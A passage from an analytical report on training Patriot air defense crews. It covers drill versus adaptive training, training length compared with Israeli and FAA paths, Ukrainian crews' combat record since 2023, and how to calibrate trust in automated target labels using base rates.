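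Four experts agreed on the model answers. To score a ranking, the program takes the difference between the soldier's rank and the experts' rank for each option, squares it and adds up the results. A score of zero means perfect agreement. In one example that Graves and colleagues give, the soldier has to rank the best three of five options, and any option left out counts as rank 4. Two of their hypothetical soldiers score as follows:

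| Option | Experts' rank | Soldier 1's rank | Squared difference | Soldier 2's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 8 |

The worst possible score here is 26. Soldier 1 scored 8 percent of that, and the program labels anything below 20 percent "similar" to the experts. Soldier 2 scored 31 percent, which is "related"; scores of 50 percent or more are "dissimilar." Soldier 2 chose the same three actions as the experts but swapped the first and third. Soldier 1 included an action the experts had rejected, but put it last. So the formula penalizes a wrong order more than a poor third choice. That is reasonable if the first action decides whether a missile gets through, but less so if the rejected action is dangerous.

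Twenty soldiers from an air defense brigade at Fort Bragg tried the course and spent an average of two hours and 13 minutes on it. Thirteen were tactical control assistants and four were warrant officers. No lieutenants took part, although a lieutenant had led every crew the researchers observed. Before they began, the soldiers answered questions about their earlier training. More than a decade after the shootdowns, six of the 20 said this training had never, or only occasionally, required them to analyze data to counter a wrong classification.

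The first problem, an anomaly in a ballistic missile track, happened to resemble the false-missile case. Fourteen soldiers chose to put the track on hold, 14 chose to report the anomaly, and one set the track for automatic engagement. Only nine asked battalion to verify the track, compared with 18 for an unknown track in the next problem. Soldiers may have skipped this step because a missile leaves less time for it.

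Average scores fell from 76 percent in the first module to 64 percent in the second and between 42 and 53 percent in the last three. The modules became harder, so the decline doesn't show whether the soldiers were learning. To measure learning, the researchers had each soldier rate their own skill in 11 areas, on a scale from 0 to 7, before and after the course. The average rating rose by half a point to one point in every area, and the rise was statistically significant in six. These six involved setting priorities and anticipating events, such as what a hostile formation intended to do. The average rating for countering wrong classifications, the area most closely related to the 2003 accidents, rose from 3.72 to 4.33, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

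These ratings are weak evidence. The soldiers rated their "before" and "after" skill only after the course, so anyone who had enjoyed it or wanted to be polite could produce an improvement by remembering their earlier skill as poor. The study had no comparison group. It also ran 11 statistical tests on the ratings of 18 people, which raised the chance of a false positive. None of the six gains would remain significant after the strictest common correction for multiple tests. With so few people, the study could also easily have missed real improvements.

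A more basic problem is that the score measures agreement with four experts. The experts had to talk to reach a consensus, and some soldiers disputed the result. One said that some answers differed because the soldier's battery had different procedures. A sound, original answer could earn a poor mark, even though the course is meant to teach people to think beyond the procedures. Graves and colleagues recognized that these problems have no absolutely correct answer and suggested that instructors discuss the disagreements with trainees. Two warrant officers who worked through the course together discussed their disagreements, and the researchers found these conversations informative. The course may therefore work better as material for discussion than as a test.

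The trainer also makes the job easier by setting no time limit and putting all the data on one page, while a real crew has to collect the data from several displays during the battle. It gives practice in weighing evidence, but little in noticing that some evidence is missing from the screen.

### The case for drill

Speed is a good reason to keep drilling. Graves and colleagues put the flight time of a shorter-range ballistic missile at about 160 seconds, and the crew has only part of that time to act. If soldiers have to remember where a control is, they have less attention left for the air picture. Drill makes handling the equipment automatic, which should matter even more under stress.

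Adaptive training also builds on drill, because a crew has to know what a normal track looks like to recognize an abnormal one. Hawley and Mares think crew drills are the wrong way to teach the air battle, but they still begin with routine expertise. They want crews to practice ordinary battles, with "no tricks and few ambiguities," until they can handle them reliably. They call a crew at this stage a novice crew, and Patriot soldiers told them that the entry-level gunnery certificate amounts to a learner's permit.

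The reformers' evidence is also somewhat one-sided. The errors of 2003 were shots at friendly aircraft, so the reviews concentrated on crews that were too ready to fire. Graves and colleagues point out that a missile with a nuclear or chemical warhead could kill far more people than a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft. Recent American combat had provided no example of a crew that let such a missile through. They also note that commanders often discourage innovation because an inexperienced officer who improvises can cause a disaster. A young lieutenant with a few months on the system may well do better by following the procedure.

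An Army experiment offers some evidence that adaptive training does not make soldiers hesitate, as critics might fear. In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues tested a course that taught officers to examine their own interpretation of a battle. The course did not reduce the officers' confidence in their assessments or make them oversensitive to new information. But the result may not carry over to deciding within a minute whether to fire, which is a different task from assessing a battlefield.

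Most of this supports drilling first and adding surprises later, as Hawley and Mares recommend. It is less clear when to switch. If Klein and Pierce are right that long drilling makes crews overconfident and rigid, a course that leaves all surprises until the end may have to undo the effects of its earlier drills. Automation also makes the early stages harder to design. On a manual system, a beginner can start with simple tasks and move on to difficult ones, but an automated system may leave the beginner with either almost nothing to do or almost everything. Hawley and colleagues asked whether soldiers should first learn on less automated equipment, but left the question for research.

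### Do the skills carry over?

Adaptive training is worth the trouble only if it prepares crews for problems that nobody has rehearsed, which psychologists call transfer. Hawley and Mares expect adaptive expertise to develop as "a natural consequence" of increasing novelty and prompt feedback over a long period. They base this on research into teams in other fields, and their guide includes no test with Patriot crews. The laboratory's later trial with the Air Defense School produced favorable reports but no published figures. Graves and colleagues judged a transfer study less feasible than asking soldiers to rate themselves, because it would have required tracking the soldiers and retesting them later. They say they cannot tell whether the course improved anyone's decisions on the job.

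A fair test would give two groups of crews the same number of training hours, one with standard drills and the other with varied scenarios and coaching. Both groups would then face a fault that neither had seen, followed by a heavy attack of real missiles to show whether the adaptive crews had become too slow. The training would have to last long enough for a difference to appear, and two hours at a laptop would probably be too short.

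## Deciding how long training takes and who stays in the job

In 2006, a newcomer could qualify for a Patriot crew in well under a year. Hawley and colleagues got varying answers from people who knew the branch, but estimated that a lieutenant needed about eight months to become a tactical control officer. This included four months in the basic officer course and as few as four learning on the job. An enlisted soldier needed about nine months to become a tactical control assistant, with 19 weeks at the school and then at least four months in a unit. More than half of the school course covered maintenance, which left less than 10 weeks for the air battle.

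To judge whether this was enough, the laboratory's team looked at the Israeli Patriot force and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both prepare people for similar work. The FAA trains the en route controllers who direct American air traffic between airports.

### The Israeli path

An Israeli recruit trained for four months to become a "low-level" tactical control assistant, who could watch in the control station under supervision and did other work around the battery. This stage lasted four months to a year, depending on how fast the recruit's skills developed. After two more months of training, the recruit became a "high-level" assistant and served as a squad leader.

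Israel chose its officer candidates from the best of these sergeants. They took a three-month officer course and a four-month air defense course, then returned to their units as low-level tactical control officers, not yet allowed on crews that answered real alerts. After a year in that role, with a great deal of simulator practice, they could be promoted to first lieutenant and take two months of tactics training. They could serve during alerts only after this, in a crew of three officers.

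The minimum times for these stages add up to 31 months, not counting time spent working as a squad leader. Battalion tactical directors came from the same crews and trained for another six weeks. Operators had to keep passing hands-on exams after they qualified, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

The two countries differed much less in how they prepared assistants than in how they prepared officers. An Israeli could become a high-level assistant in 10 months, compared with nine for an American, although the Israeli courses covered only the air battle. But every Israeli tactical control officer had already worked as an assistant and then spent a year as an apprentice officer, while an American lieutenant could take charge of a crew without having done either.

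### The air traffic controller's path

The FAA tested aspiring air traffic controllers for aptitude and ability to learn before training them. Those who passed spent four months at its academy in Oklahoma City, mostly in simulators, with about two instructors for each student. One instructor coached the student through the exercise while the other checked particular skills. The instructors were retired controllers.

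Graduates then served an apprenticeship at the center where they would work, which took two to three years depending on how complex its airspace was. They could direct traffic alone only after they had shown they could do the job and a mentor judged them ready. Controllers who moved to another center had to start the apprenticeship again, though experienced ones could finish it faster.

The table sets these paths side by side. Its last column converts months to hours at 40 hours a week with no leave.

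| Job | Courses | Time in the unit or center | Minimum total | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 1,390 |
| US Patriot assistant | nearly 5 months | 4 months | 9 months | 1,560 |
| Israeli Patriot officer | 15 months | 16 months | 31 months | 5,370 |
| US en route controller | 4 months | 24–36 months | 28–40 months | 4,850–6,930 |

Hawley and colleagues did not claim that either organization had found the right length of training, and they gave no error rates to show whether the longer training worked better. Both organizations also selected people carefully, so if Israeli officers made better decisions, it could have been because Israel promoted its best sergeants rather than because it trained them for 31 months.

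Controllers also learn much more on the job than Patriot crews do, because they handle live traffic and soon see whether an instruction worked. A Patriot crew can watch a screen for months without seeing a hostile track, so it has to get most of its practice at fighting from simulators. The Israelis ran their on-the-job training this way.

### The 5,000-hour figure

The report's standard for training time came from Donald Norman, who said a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. Hawley and colleagues also cite the psychologists Ericsson and Charness, who put the figure at 10,000 hours, and they remark that the answer depends on what one means by an expert. Two years is optimistic even for 5,000 hours, since it requires 48 hours of practice every week. At 40 hours a week, it would take 29 months.

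The American assistant's nine months come to less than a third of 5,000 hours. Without the maintenance lessons, the total falls below 1,100 hours, even if the soldier spends every working hour in the unit on the air battle.

The Israeli and FAA totals look much better, but they count time in preparation, not hours of coached practice. Hardly anyone could get 5,000 hours of simulated air battle. Even the intensive tests before a Patriot battalion deploys include at most three hours of simulated fighting a day, and at that pace a crew would need almost seven years of working days to reach 5,000 hours. Planning and after-action reviews are also practice, so counting them would shorten that time, but the 5,000-hour figure is still only a rough guide.

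Later research also weakens the case for a fixed number. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara et al., 2014) pooled earlier studies and found that practice accounted for 26 percent of the variation in performance at games but less than 1 percent in the professions. Professionals may still have needed their training, because practice can't explain differences between people who have all trained for about the same time. But the finding suggests that the Army could add many hours of training without getting much better supervisors if it ignored whom it selected and how it taught them.

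Hawley and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how long training should take. They count fixed course lengths among their "Training Demons" and want soldiers to finish when they reach a standard, but they also write that "there is no way to avoid the 5,000 hour rule." Training to a standard is easier to defend, because it would let a quick learner qualify early and hold back someone who had put in the hours without learning to question the system.

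People in the branch have worked with much shorter training times. An air defender quoted in Defense.info's *Visiting the US Army's "Silent Service"* thought it took four to six months to develop a well-trained crew. The Army later taught Patriot to experienced Ukrainian air defenders in ten weeks. Neither case disproves Norman's estimate, because a crew can be good enough to fight long before its members are experts. It is unclear whether such a crew can also catch the system's mistakes.

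### What the courses look like now

The school courses are about as long as they were in 2006. Fort Sill's *AIT Advanced Individual Training*, a recruiting page from the post that houses the Air Defense School, lists 20 weeks for enlisted fire control operators, one week more than in 2006, after 10 weeks of basic training.

New officers take a course of 18 weeks and three days, with 697 academic hours, according to the Fires Center of Excellence's *ADA BOLC-B Individual Student Assessment Plan* (2022). Much of it covers leadership, planning and general soldiering. Graves and colleagues had found that the course gave new lieutenants only an orientation to Patriot because most of them went to units without it. By 2022 the course had separate tracks, and lieutenants bound for Patriot units took three modules on preparing the system and fighting with it.

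Those modules account for 500 of the 1,445 points a student can earn. The last practical exam gives each student an air battle of about 30 minutes, including a five-minute drill to get the system ready. The exam is worth 100 points, the same as a paper on culture that students write earlier in the course, though points don't measure teaching time. A half-hour battle is a small sample of a job that consists mostly of waiting for something unusual.

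Selected officers can return later for Patriot Top Gun, which adds six weeks and 216 academic hours, according to its *Individual Student Assessment Plan (ISAP) Patriot Top Gun* (2022). It ends with students presenting an air defense plan to a panel. This is useful preparation for advising a commander, but most people at the consoles will have to learn the air battle in their units, and that depends on how long they stay there.

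### Keeping people in the control station

According to Fort Sill's *What We do*, officers may move on after 18 to 24 months at platoon level to become a battery's executive officer or a battalion's tactical director. By then, a lieutenant has worked roughly 3,900 to 4,900 hours in air defense, including the basic course. Even if all 4,900 hours counted as practice, the officer would leave the crew just short of Norman's minimum. Actual practice time is far lower, because a lieutenant also has a platoon to run. An officer who becomes a tactical director at least keeps using the skills learned at the control station, but one who becomes an executive officer may not.

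Enlisted soldiers also get less time at the console than their job title suggests. Graves and colleagues report that most graduates of the operator course went first to other duties in the battery or battalion, and fewer went to the control station or the battalion's center. This fits Hawley's 2017 complaint that routine personnel practices kept crews from becoming expert.

Units have their own reason to train crews quickly, because a battery needs at least two certified crews to count as ready and could need three to operate around the clock in eight-hour shifts. A commander who kept a lieutenant as an apprentice for a year, as the Israelis did, would officially be short a crew. Hawley and colleagues said that the Army would have to change how it counts qualified crews, but they doubted that its personnel system could handle this.

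Hawley and colleagues took their model for a longer career from Army aviation. Many Army pilots are warrant officers, who keep flying throughout their careers, while commissioned officers eventually move to staff jobs and command. They had heard that instructor pilots demanded more of warrant officer students for this reason. They thought supervising an automated air defense system was at least as demanding as flying and should offer a similar career.

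Patriot already has warrant officers, but the Army mostly uses them to maintain equipment. Graves and colleagues describe candidates who had distinguished themselves as sergeants, preferably with two years as a tactical control assistant or in a comparable post. They then took a 35-week course, with only six or seven weeks on tactics. Several told the researchers they had served as tactical control officers, but every officer the researchers saw in that role was a lieutenant. A more recent course for one warrant officer specialty has three weeks of logistics and 22 of maintenance, according to the U.S. Army Air Defense Artillery School's *Air and Missile Defense System Technician* (2024). Its graduates may know the equipment better than anyone else in the battery.

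The Army could therefore adopt much of the proposal by putting more of its existing experts at the consoles. But air defense officers can command a battery as early as their fifth year, and lieutenants who never ran a crew would later command people whose work they had not done. Pairing each lieutenant with a warrant officer would avoid this, though it would take warrant officers away from maintenance.

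### A force with little time to spare

Heavy demand for Patriot makes any longer apprenticeship harder to arrange. In July 2025, General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, called the Patriot force "our most stressed force element," as Trevithick (2025) reported in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*. One of the Army's 15 deployable Patriot battalions was out of action for a major overhaul, and another had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days, about as long as some lieutenants spend at platoon level. The strain continued in 2026, when Task & Purpose described air defenders as among the Army's most often deployed soldiers, and Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026) noted that the Army had sent crews to the Middle East from as far away as South Korea.

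None of these accounts measures how much training the deployments displaced, but the shifts leave little time for it. If three crews share a control station around the clock, each is on watch for 56 hours a week, or 84 if there are only two crews, not counting training.

Crews can also learn things on deployment that they can't learn in a school. The battalion in the Middle East helped defend Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles in June 2025, in what the Pentagon called the largest salvo of Patriot interceptors ever fired. But crews fighting real missiles succeed mainly by letting the automation work. They get little practice with friendly aircraft that look like missiles, and could even become less inclined to suspect that an apparent missile is a friendly aircraft.

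The Army plans to add four battalions to relieve the strain, though Mingus gave no timetable. At first, the new battalions will increase the demand for experienced people. A typical battalion has three to five firing batteries, so with three control station crews per battery, the four battalions would need 36 to 60 more crews. The Army can take veterans from existing battalions, which would weaken those units, or fill the new crews mostly with beginners.

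A new enlisted specialty, 14W, may also change how soldiers divide their time. Army Times' *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (2026) cites an Army spokesman as saying that 14W would merge the specialties of Patriot operators and launcher crews. Colonel Angela Chipman, of the Army's personnel staff, told Task & Purpose that both existing specialties would stay, slightly smaller, alongside about 300 soldiers in the new one. A Small Wars Journal article, which expected a merger, raised concerns that deployed crews would have no time for the extra training and that each soldier would have to master two complex jobs. If Chipman is right, the new repairers could take over some of the operators' maintenance work, and the school could spend the weeks saved on maintenance training teaching the air battle.

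## Shortening the course: Ukrainian Patriot crews since 2023

The Army's ten-week course for Ukrainian soldiers is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether Patriot crews need long training. The first class arrived at Fort Sill in January 2023 and went to war that spring. By Hawley's standards, ten weeks is barely enough to produce an apprentice. But the evidence is limited because the soldiers were already experienced air defenders, and because the war has tested some parts of a supervisor's job much more severely than others.

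### Ten weeks at Fort Sill

Ukraine sent 65 soldiers, chosen for their air defense experience. Many had served on the S-300, a Soviet-made missile system, according to an Associated Press report in Defense News.

According to the Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Training of Ukrainian Armed Forces* (2024), Patriot operators, launcher crews and maintainers normally take separate courses of 8 to 24 weeks. For the Ukrainians, Fort Sill ran four of these courses at once and split the longest, the maintenance course, between two groups. Instructors cut the introductory lessons from days to hours by skipping lectures and going straight to the equipment. They also taught 10 hours a day, six days a week.

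That schedule comes to 600 hours, compared with 800 for the American operator course at 40 hours a week, so the difference in hours is smaller than the difference in weeks. A Ukrainian operator who spent all 600 hours learning to run the system would have had at least 50 percent more air battle training than the American course offered in 2006. The Ukrainians saved more time after the course, by skipping the months an American spent qualifying in a unit.

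The trainees also changed what Fort Sill taught. In Carberry's *Ukrainians a 'Quick Study' on Patriot System; U.S. Army Taking Notes*, a senior leader there says the course began with a standard script, but the Ukrainians soon "took over part of their training." They designed scenarios around the tactics Russian forces were using against them and rearranged some of the crew positions. This looks like adaptive expertise, much of which they evidently had before they arrived.

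The same leader said Patriot gave the Ukrainians far more help in deciding when and how to engage than their old systems, on which they had made many of the calculations by hand. Hawley and colleagues had asked whether soldiers should learn on less automated equipment first, and these soldiers happened to have done so. That experience may have helped them understand what Patriot's software was doing for them, but it could also have left them too impressed by it. Nobody published a measurement of either effect.

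From April 1 to 14, the graduates trained in Poland on the equipment they would take home, and American officers taught them where to place a battery to protect the most important sites. They had 12 weeks of instruction in all.

### What the inspector general checked

The audit found the Patriot training sufficient to ensure that the Ukrainians could operate and maintain the system, and made no recommendations about it. The auditors spent four days at Fort Sill in February 2023, watching classes and interviewing American instructors and two Ukrainian officers. They also read the lesson plans, the Army's assessments of the trainees and its after-action reports, and held a teleconference with the command that ran the Polish phase. They did not test the crews themselves.

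According to the audit, American officials in Poland signed off each training objective on a checklist once the Ukrainians had demonstrated the task, such as moving the battery's power plant. Instructors also caught and corrected weaknesses, such as rough handling of fiber-optic cable. At Fort Sill, the auditors watched timed simulator exercises, including one in which trainees identified and shot down hostile targets and saw where the wreckage might land.

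These checks are sensible, but American crews before 2003 could have passed most of them. The audit describes no exercise in which the software misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew had to notice. The auditors criticized the Army for not formally assessing the Ukrainian infantry battalions it was training in Germany, so their favorable verdict on the Patriot course deserves some trust. But that verdict is about operating the system, not knowing when to overrule it.

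The Ukrainian officers told the auditors they would have liked more time on the real system, with live fire. The command in Poland reported that a longer stay would have allowed exercises with live rounds and real aircraft. The crews apparently went to war without practicing on Patriot with real friendly aircraft overhead, the situation that went wrong in Iraq.

The short course also postponed some of the training. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Sustainment Strategies for the PATRIOT Air Defense Systems* (2024) found that the department had no strategy for keeping Ukraine's batteries working. The department had taught basic operation and maintenance but no advanced maintenance, and had set up no facility for major repairs or technical calibration. A 12-month contract provided remote maintenance advice. Officials disagreed about how long the first spare parts should last.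 Some assumed 90 days, but several parts took three years or more to make and deliver.

The department largely accepted the recommendations, which were still open when the evaluation was published in February 2024. Maintenance also affects supervision, because a crew can't judge a track well if a poorly maintained radar is giving it bad data.

### From the first Kinzhal to empty launchers

On the night of May 4, 2023, a Ukrainian crew used Patriot to shoot down a Kinzhal, a ballistic missile that Russia launches from aircraft. The interception, which the Pentagon confirmed, came 20 days after the training in Poland ended. It was Ukraine's first known use of the system, according to AP's *Ukraine downs Russian hypersonic missile with US Patriot*. Defensemirror.com's *U.S. Confirms Patriot Systems in Ukraine Shot down Russian Hypersonic Missile* (2023) relayed a CNN report that the crew had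 trained in Oklahoma and had no American advisers on the battlefield.

The crews faced a harder test on May 16, when Russia attacked Kyiv from the air, sea and land. *Ukraine thwarts Russia's 'exceptional' missile assault on Kyiv* (Kullab, 2023) reported that Ukrainian officials said they had shot down all 18 missiles, six of them Kinzhals. Russia said a Kinzhal had destroyed a Patriot system. Two American officials said a system had probably been damaged but not destroyed, according to the Inquirer's *In first, Kyiv says shot down volley of Russian ‘hypersonic’ missiles*. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2023) says American officials later confirmed that a Kinzhal had hit the system. If so, Ukraine's claim to have shot down every missile was wrong, but the defense was still remarkable for crews who had finished training a month earlier.

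The results were much worse by 2025. Ukrainian and Western officials told the Financial Times that the share of ballistic missiles intercepted had fallen from about 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September. Army Recognition's *Russia upgrades Iskander and Kinzhal missiles to overwhelm Ukraine’s Patriot defense systems* attributes these figures to the area around Kyiv. The officials said Russia had modified its Kinzhal and ground-launched Iskander missiles. The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses* (2025) describes the modified missiles as veering off course near the target and then diving steeply. Patriot's software has to predict where a missile will be when the interceptor arrives, so a late turn can make the interceptor miss even when the crew fired correctly.

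RUSI's *Iskander*, a 2025 analysis from a British defense institute, is more cautious about the cause. It says a steeper flight path is plausible, since a faster missile can turn harder, but notes that the PAC-3 has hit test targets that were much faster than an Iskander. Better decoys are another possible cause. It says larger salvos were probably not the cause, because Ukraine seemed to do better against Iskanders when Russia fired more of them.

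The rate recovered for a time, and KAS, a German political foundation, put it at 35 percent in March 2026. From September to November 24, it fell to about 8 percent, with Ukraine intercepting 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*. The figures below cover slightly different sets of missiles, so only the large changes mean much.

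| Period | Launched | Intercepted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025 | 128 | 20 | 16% | RUSI |
| June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% | RUSI |
| October 1–24, 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% | RUSI |
| March 2026 | not given | not given | 35% | KAS |
| September to November 24, 2026 | 331 (estimate) | 26 | 8% | The New Voice of Ukraine |

The latest fall probably has more to do with supply than with skill. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October that the United States had sent an average of 12 Patriot interceptors a month during 2026, while Ukraine needed to stop about 150 missiles a month (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine receives 12 Patriot missiles per month from US, Zelensky says*). The estimate of 331 launches in 83 days is about 120 a month. At that rate, the crews would have stopped 10 percent if each of the 12 interceptors had destroyed a missile, and they actually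 stopped 8 percent. This calculation is rough because Ukraine may also have had older stocks and other systems, but even perfect crews could not have done much better with so few interceptors.

An aviation expert quoted in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Patriot batteries struggle to down Russian ballistic missiles without U.S. alerts* said that delays in American satellite warnings were making crews use more interceptors.

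The missile shortage is not close to ending. The United States has approved the sale of 500 PAC-3s but will deliver them only after 2030, according to *Why Ukraine's new Patriot deal won't solve its biggest air defense problem?* (Mukhina, 2026). *Ukraine still lacks the Pentagon's approval for missiles against Russian ballistic strikes* (Zoria, 2026) reported that on December 4 Ukraine was still waiting for the Pentagon to approve batches of missiles, while NATO insisted that nothing was blocked.

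### The F-16 lost in August 2024

On August 26, 2024, a Ukrainian F-16 crashed during a mass Russian missile and drone attack, killing its pilot, Oleksii Mes. Ukraine had received its first F-16s only weeks before. Some people asked whether the pilots had rushed through training (Breaking Defense, 2024), and others asked whether a Patriot crew had shot the jet down.

Maryana Bezuhla, a member of Ukraine's parliament, said that a Patriot had shot down the Ukrainian F-16 that crashed, and alleged that Ukraine had covered up at least three such incidents. The air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, rebuked her and said the investigation would establish what had happened, according to Bukvy's *Ukrainian air force chief responds to MP’s misleading F-16 crash claims*. Zelensky dismissed Oleshchuk four days after the crash.

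Press accounts conflict on whether a Patriot shot down the F-16. The Kyiv Independent's *F-16 fighter jet unlikely shot down by friendly fire* cites two reports from August 31. In the New York Times, two senior American military officials called friendly fire from a Patriot unlikely, while the Telegraph reported that the early investigation pointed to friendly fire.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that a Patriot might have been responsible. According to EurAsian Times' *Patriot Missile Shot Down Ukraine’s F-16 Fighter Jet*, its sources suggested that the cause could have been that the Patriots sent to Ukraine lacked Link 16, a secure network that gives users a live picture of the battle. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Dynamics F-16AM Block 20 Fighting Falcon 80-3600* lists the circumstances as unknown and says the jet seems to have hit the ground largely in one piece.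 This doesn't rule out a Patriot, because an interceptor exploding nearby could bring down an aircraft without breaking it apart.

The jet crashed while defending against the attack, and Mes died, but it has not been established that a Patriot hit it. If the Wall Street Journal's sources are right, the accident would resemble the loss of the Tornado, when the battery also lacked the wider air picture. More weeks at Fort Sill would not have supplied the missing network, but they might have taught the crew to be more careful without it.

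Russia's Investigative Committee separately alleges that on January 24, 2024, a Ukrainian Patriot shot down a Russian military transport plane carrying 65 Ukrainian prisoners of war to an exchange. This is one side's account. Even if it is accurate, it would be weak evidence of whether the crew could catch a software mistake, because the committee alleges that someone ordered the attack, and the aircraft really was Russian.

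### Separating the explanations

The trainees' prior experience was probably the main reason the course could be short, and instructors shortened lessons once they saw how much the trainees knew. If three crews had shared a station since the invasion, each soldier would have stood watch for 56 hours a week and reached Fort Sill with about 2,600 hours on duty. The course would bring the total to about 3,200, not counting any peacetime service. Time on watch is not coached practice, and the soldiers' actual records are not public, but comparing Norman's 5,000 hours with the ten-week course alone plainly leaves out the soldiers' earlier experience.

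The senior leader at Fort Sill concluded from this that a soldier with a solid grounding in missile defense can move to another system without much difficulty, so the Army might train people faster as it modernizes. That is a reasonable argument for shorter conversion courses, but not for shortening the training of a new lieutenant with no air defense experience.

Motivation also helped. Roaten's *Ukrainian troops trained on Patriot faster than expected* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman credited the trainees' eagerness when he announced that they had finished sooner than expected. When a Patriot vehicle leaked coolant, the Ukrainians fixed it in 20 minutes, although an instructor said the same repair would have taken him three weeks to arrange. People who expect to be under attack within a month have good reason to pay attention. The effect of motivation can't be separated from that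 of experience, though, because Ukraine sent soldiers who had both.

Combat then gave crews who had kept up with the course's pace the regular practice against real missiles that few American crews get. KAS counted 108 ballistic missiles in October 2025 alone, compared with the nine that Patriot engaged in the whole 2003 campaign. Not all of them came within range of a Patriot, but crews around Kyiv had little of the boredom that worried General Vane. They also learned quickly whether a shot had worked. If crews kept improving after the short course, this practice may explain why, but it cannot explain the interception of May 4, which came before they had much of it.

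In Iraq, friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Ukraine closed its skies to civilian traffic when the invasion began, and its air force is small, so a fast track heading for Kyiv during an attack is very likely to be hostile. These conditions are much closer to the ones engineers had in mind when they designed Patriot's automatic logic. A crew that trusted the system would usually be right, so the war has been less of a test of the ability that American crews lacked. Crews need that ability more when Ukrainian pilots are hunting missiles and drones in the same airspace, as Mes did.

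None of this shows how the length of the course affects performance. A test would need to compare soldiers with similar backgrounds, some trained for ten weeks and some for a year, facing the same attacks with the same supply of interceptors. The Ukrainian record does show that experienced, motivated people can learn to fight with Patriot in about three months, so not everyone needs years on the system to be useful.

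### What an interception rate leaves out

An interception rate is the number of enemy missiles destroyed divided by the number launched. It excludes friendly aircraft and false tracks, so it doesn't measure whether a crew held fire when it should have.

Suppose two crews each face 100 enemy missiles and 10 friendly aircraft that the software has labeled as missiles. The first crew accepts every label and fires at all 110 tracks. The second questions labels that seem odd and holds fire on nine of the ten aircraft, but hesitates too long over two real missiles. If half the shots at missiles succeed, the first crew intercepts 50 and the second 49. The first crew has a slightly higher interception rate, although it fired on ten friendly aircraft and the second crew fired on one.

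The rate is also an imperfect measure of skill against missiles, because it mostly reflects where the batteries were and what they had left to fire. RUSI counted 345 attacks with Iskanders or Kinzhals between September 2022 and October 2025, and in 273 of them Ukraine intercepted none. Ukraine had no Patriots for the first several months of that period, and many of the missiles were probably aimed at places that none of its six batteries covered. The results were also uneven, with six engagements producing more than three-quarters of the interceptions in the summer of 2025.

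To judge how well the crews decide when to override Patriot, researchers would need a record of every track the system misclassified and what the crew did about it, and a count of the friendly aircraft that flew within range. The count matters because a crew that almost never has a friendly jet in its sector could accept all of the software's classifications for years without shooting one down.

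## Defining and measuring the right amount of trust

A "hostile" label was much more likely to be right over Kyiv than over Iraq in 2003, so trainers need to know how much trust a label deserves in a given situation, rather than just aiming for more or less. They also need a way to measure whether their soldiers are getting closer to that amount.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe appropriate trust in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and capability. It can fail through overtrust, which may lead to misuse, or distrust, which may lead to disuse.

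Resolution is how precisely a person's trust follows changes in a system's capability. Suppose half of a system's labels come in easy conditions, where they are right 99 percent of the time, and half in confusing ones, where they are right 50 percent of the time. A soldier who assumes every label is 75 percent likely to be right is almost perfectly calibrated on average, but trusts the system too much in confusing conditions and too little in easy ones.

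Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A crew whose trust has high functional specificity might trust Patriot to follow a track accurately but doubt its classification of that track. If the crew's trust also had high temporal specificity, it would fall when a nearby radar began causing interference and recover when the interference stopped.

A system's past record is a poor guide to such differences because it averages over many conditions. Lee and See call this record performance information, and distinguish it from information about process (how the automation works) and purpose (what its designers meant it to do). Patriot's Gulf War record was performance information. To see where that record might not apply, crews in 2003 also needed to know that the system's classification criteria were broad (process) and that its logic originated in Safeguard (purpose).

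### What a "hostile" label is worth

Even a crew that knows how accurate an aid is can misjudge its labels, because the chance that a label is right also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of tracks that are hostile. Suppose an aid labels 99 percent of hostile tracks "hostile" but also gives that label to 1 percent of friendly tracks. If 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, the aid will on average label 9.9 of them correctly, but it will also label 9.9 of the 990 friendly tracks "hostile," so a "hostile" label is right only half the time. If 500 of the tracks are hostile, the aid will on average produce 495 correct "hostile" labels and five false ones, so the label is right 99 percent of the time.

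| Hostile tracks in 1,000 | Correct "hostile" labels | False "hostile" labels | Chance that a "hostile" label is right | Chance that a "friendly" label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% | 1% |

The aid is equally good in every row, but the right amount of trust in each label changes. As hostile tracks become more common, the "hostile" label becomes more reliable and the "friendly" label becomes less reliable.

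The table uses Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to apply to odds. This aid is 99 times as likely to label a track "hostile" when the track is hostile as when it is friendly, so the label multiplies the odds that the track is hostile by 99. For example, it raises odds of 1 to 99 to even odds, and even odds to 99 to 1.

Telling a crew that the system is "99 percent accurate" is therefore not enough. The crew also has to estimate how much of the traffic is hostile, using intelligence reports, airspace orders and the time of day. That estimate will be rough and may change several times during a shift.

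### When to act on the label

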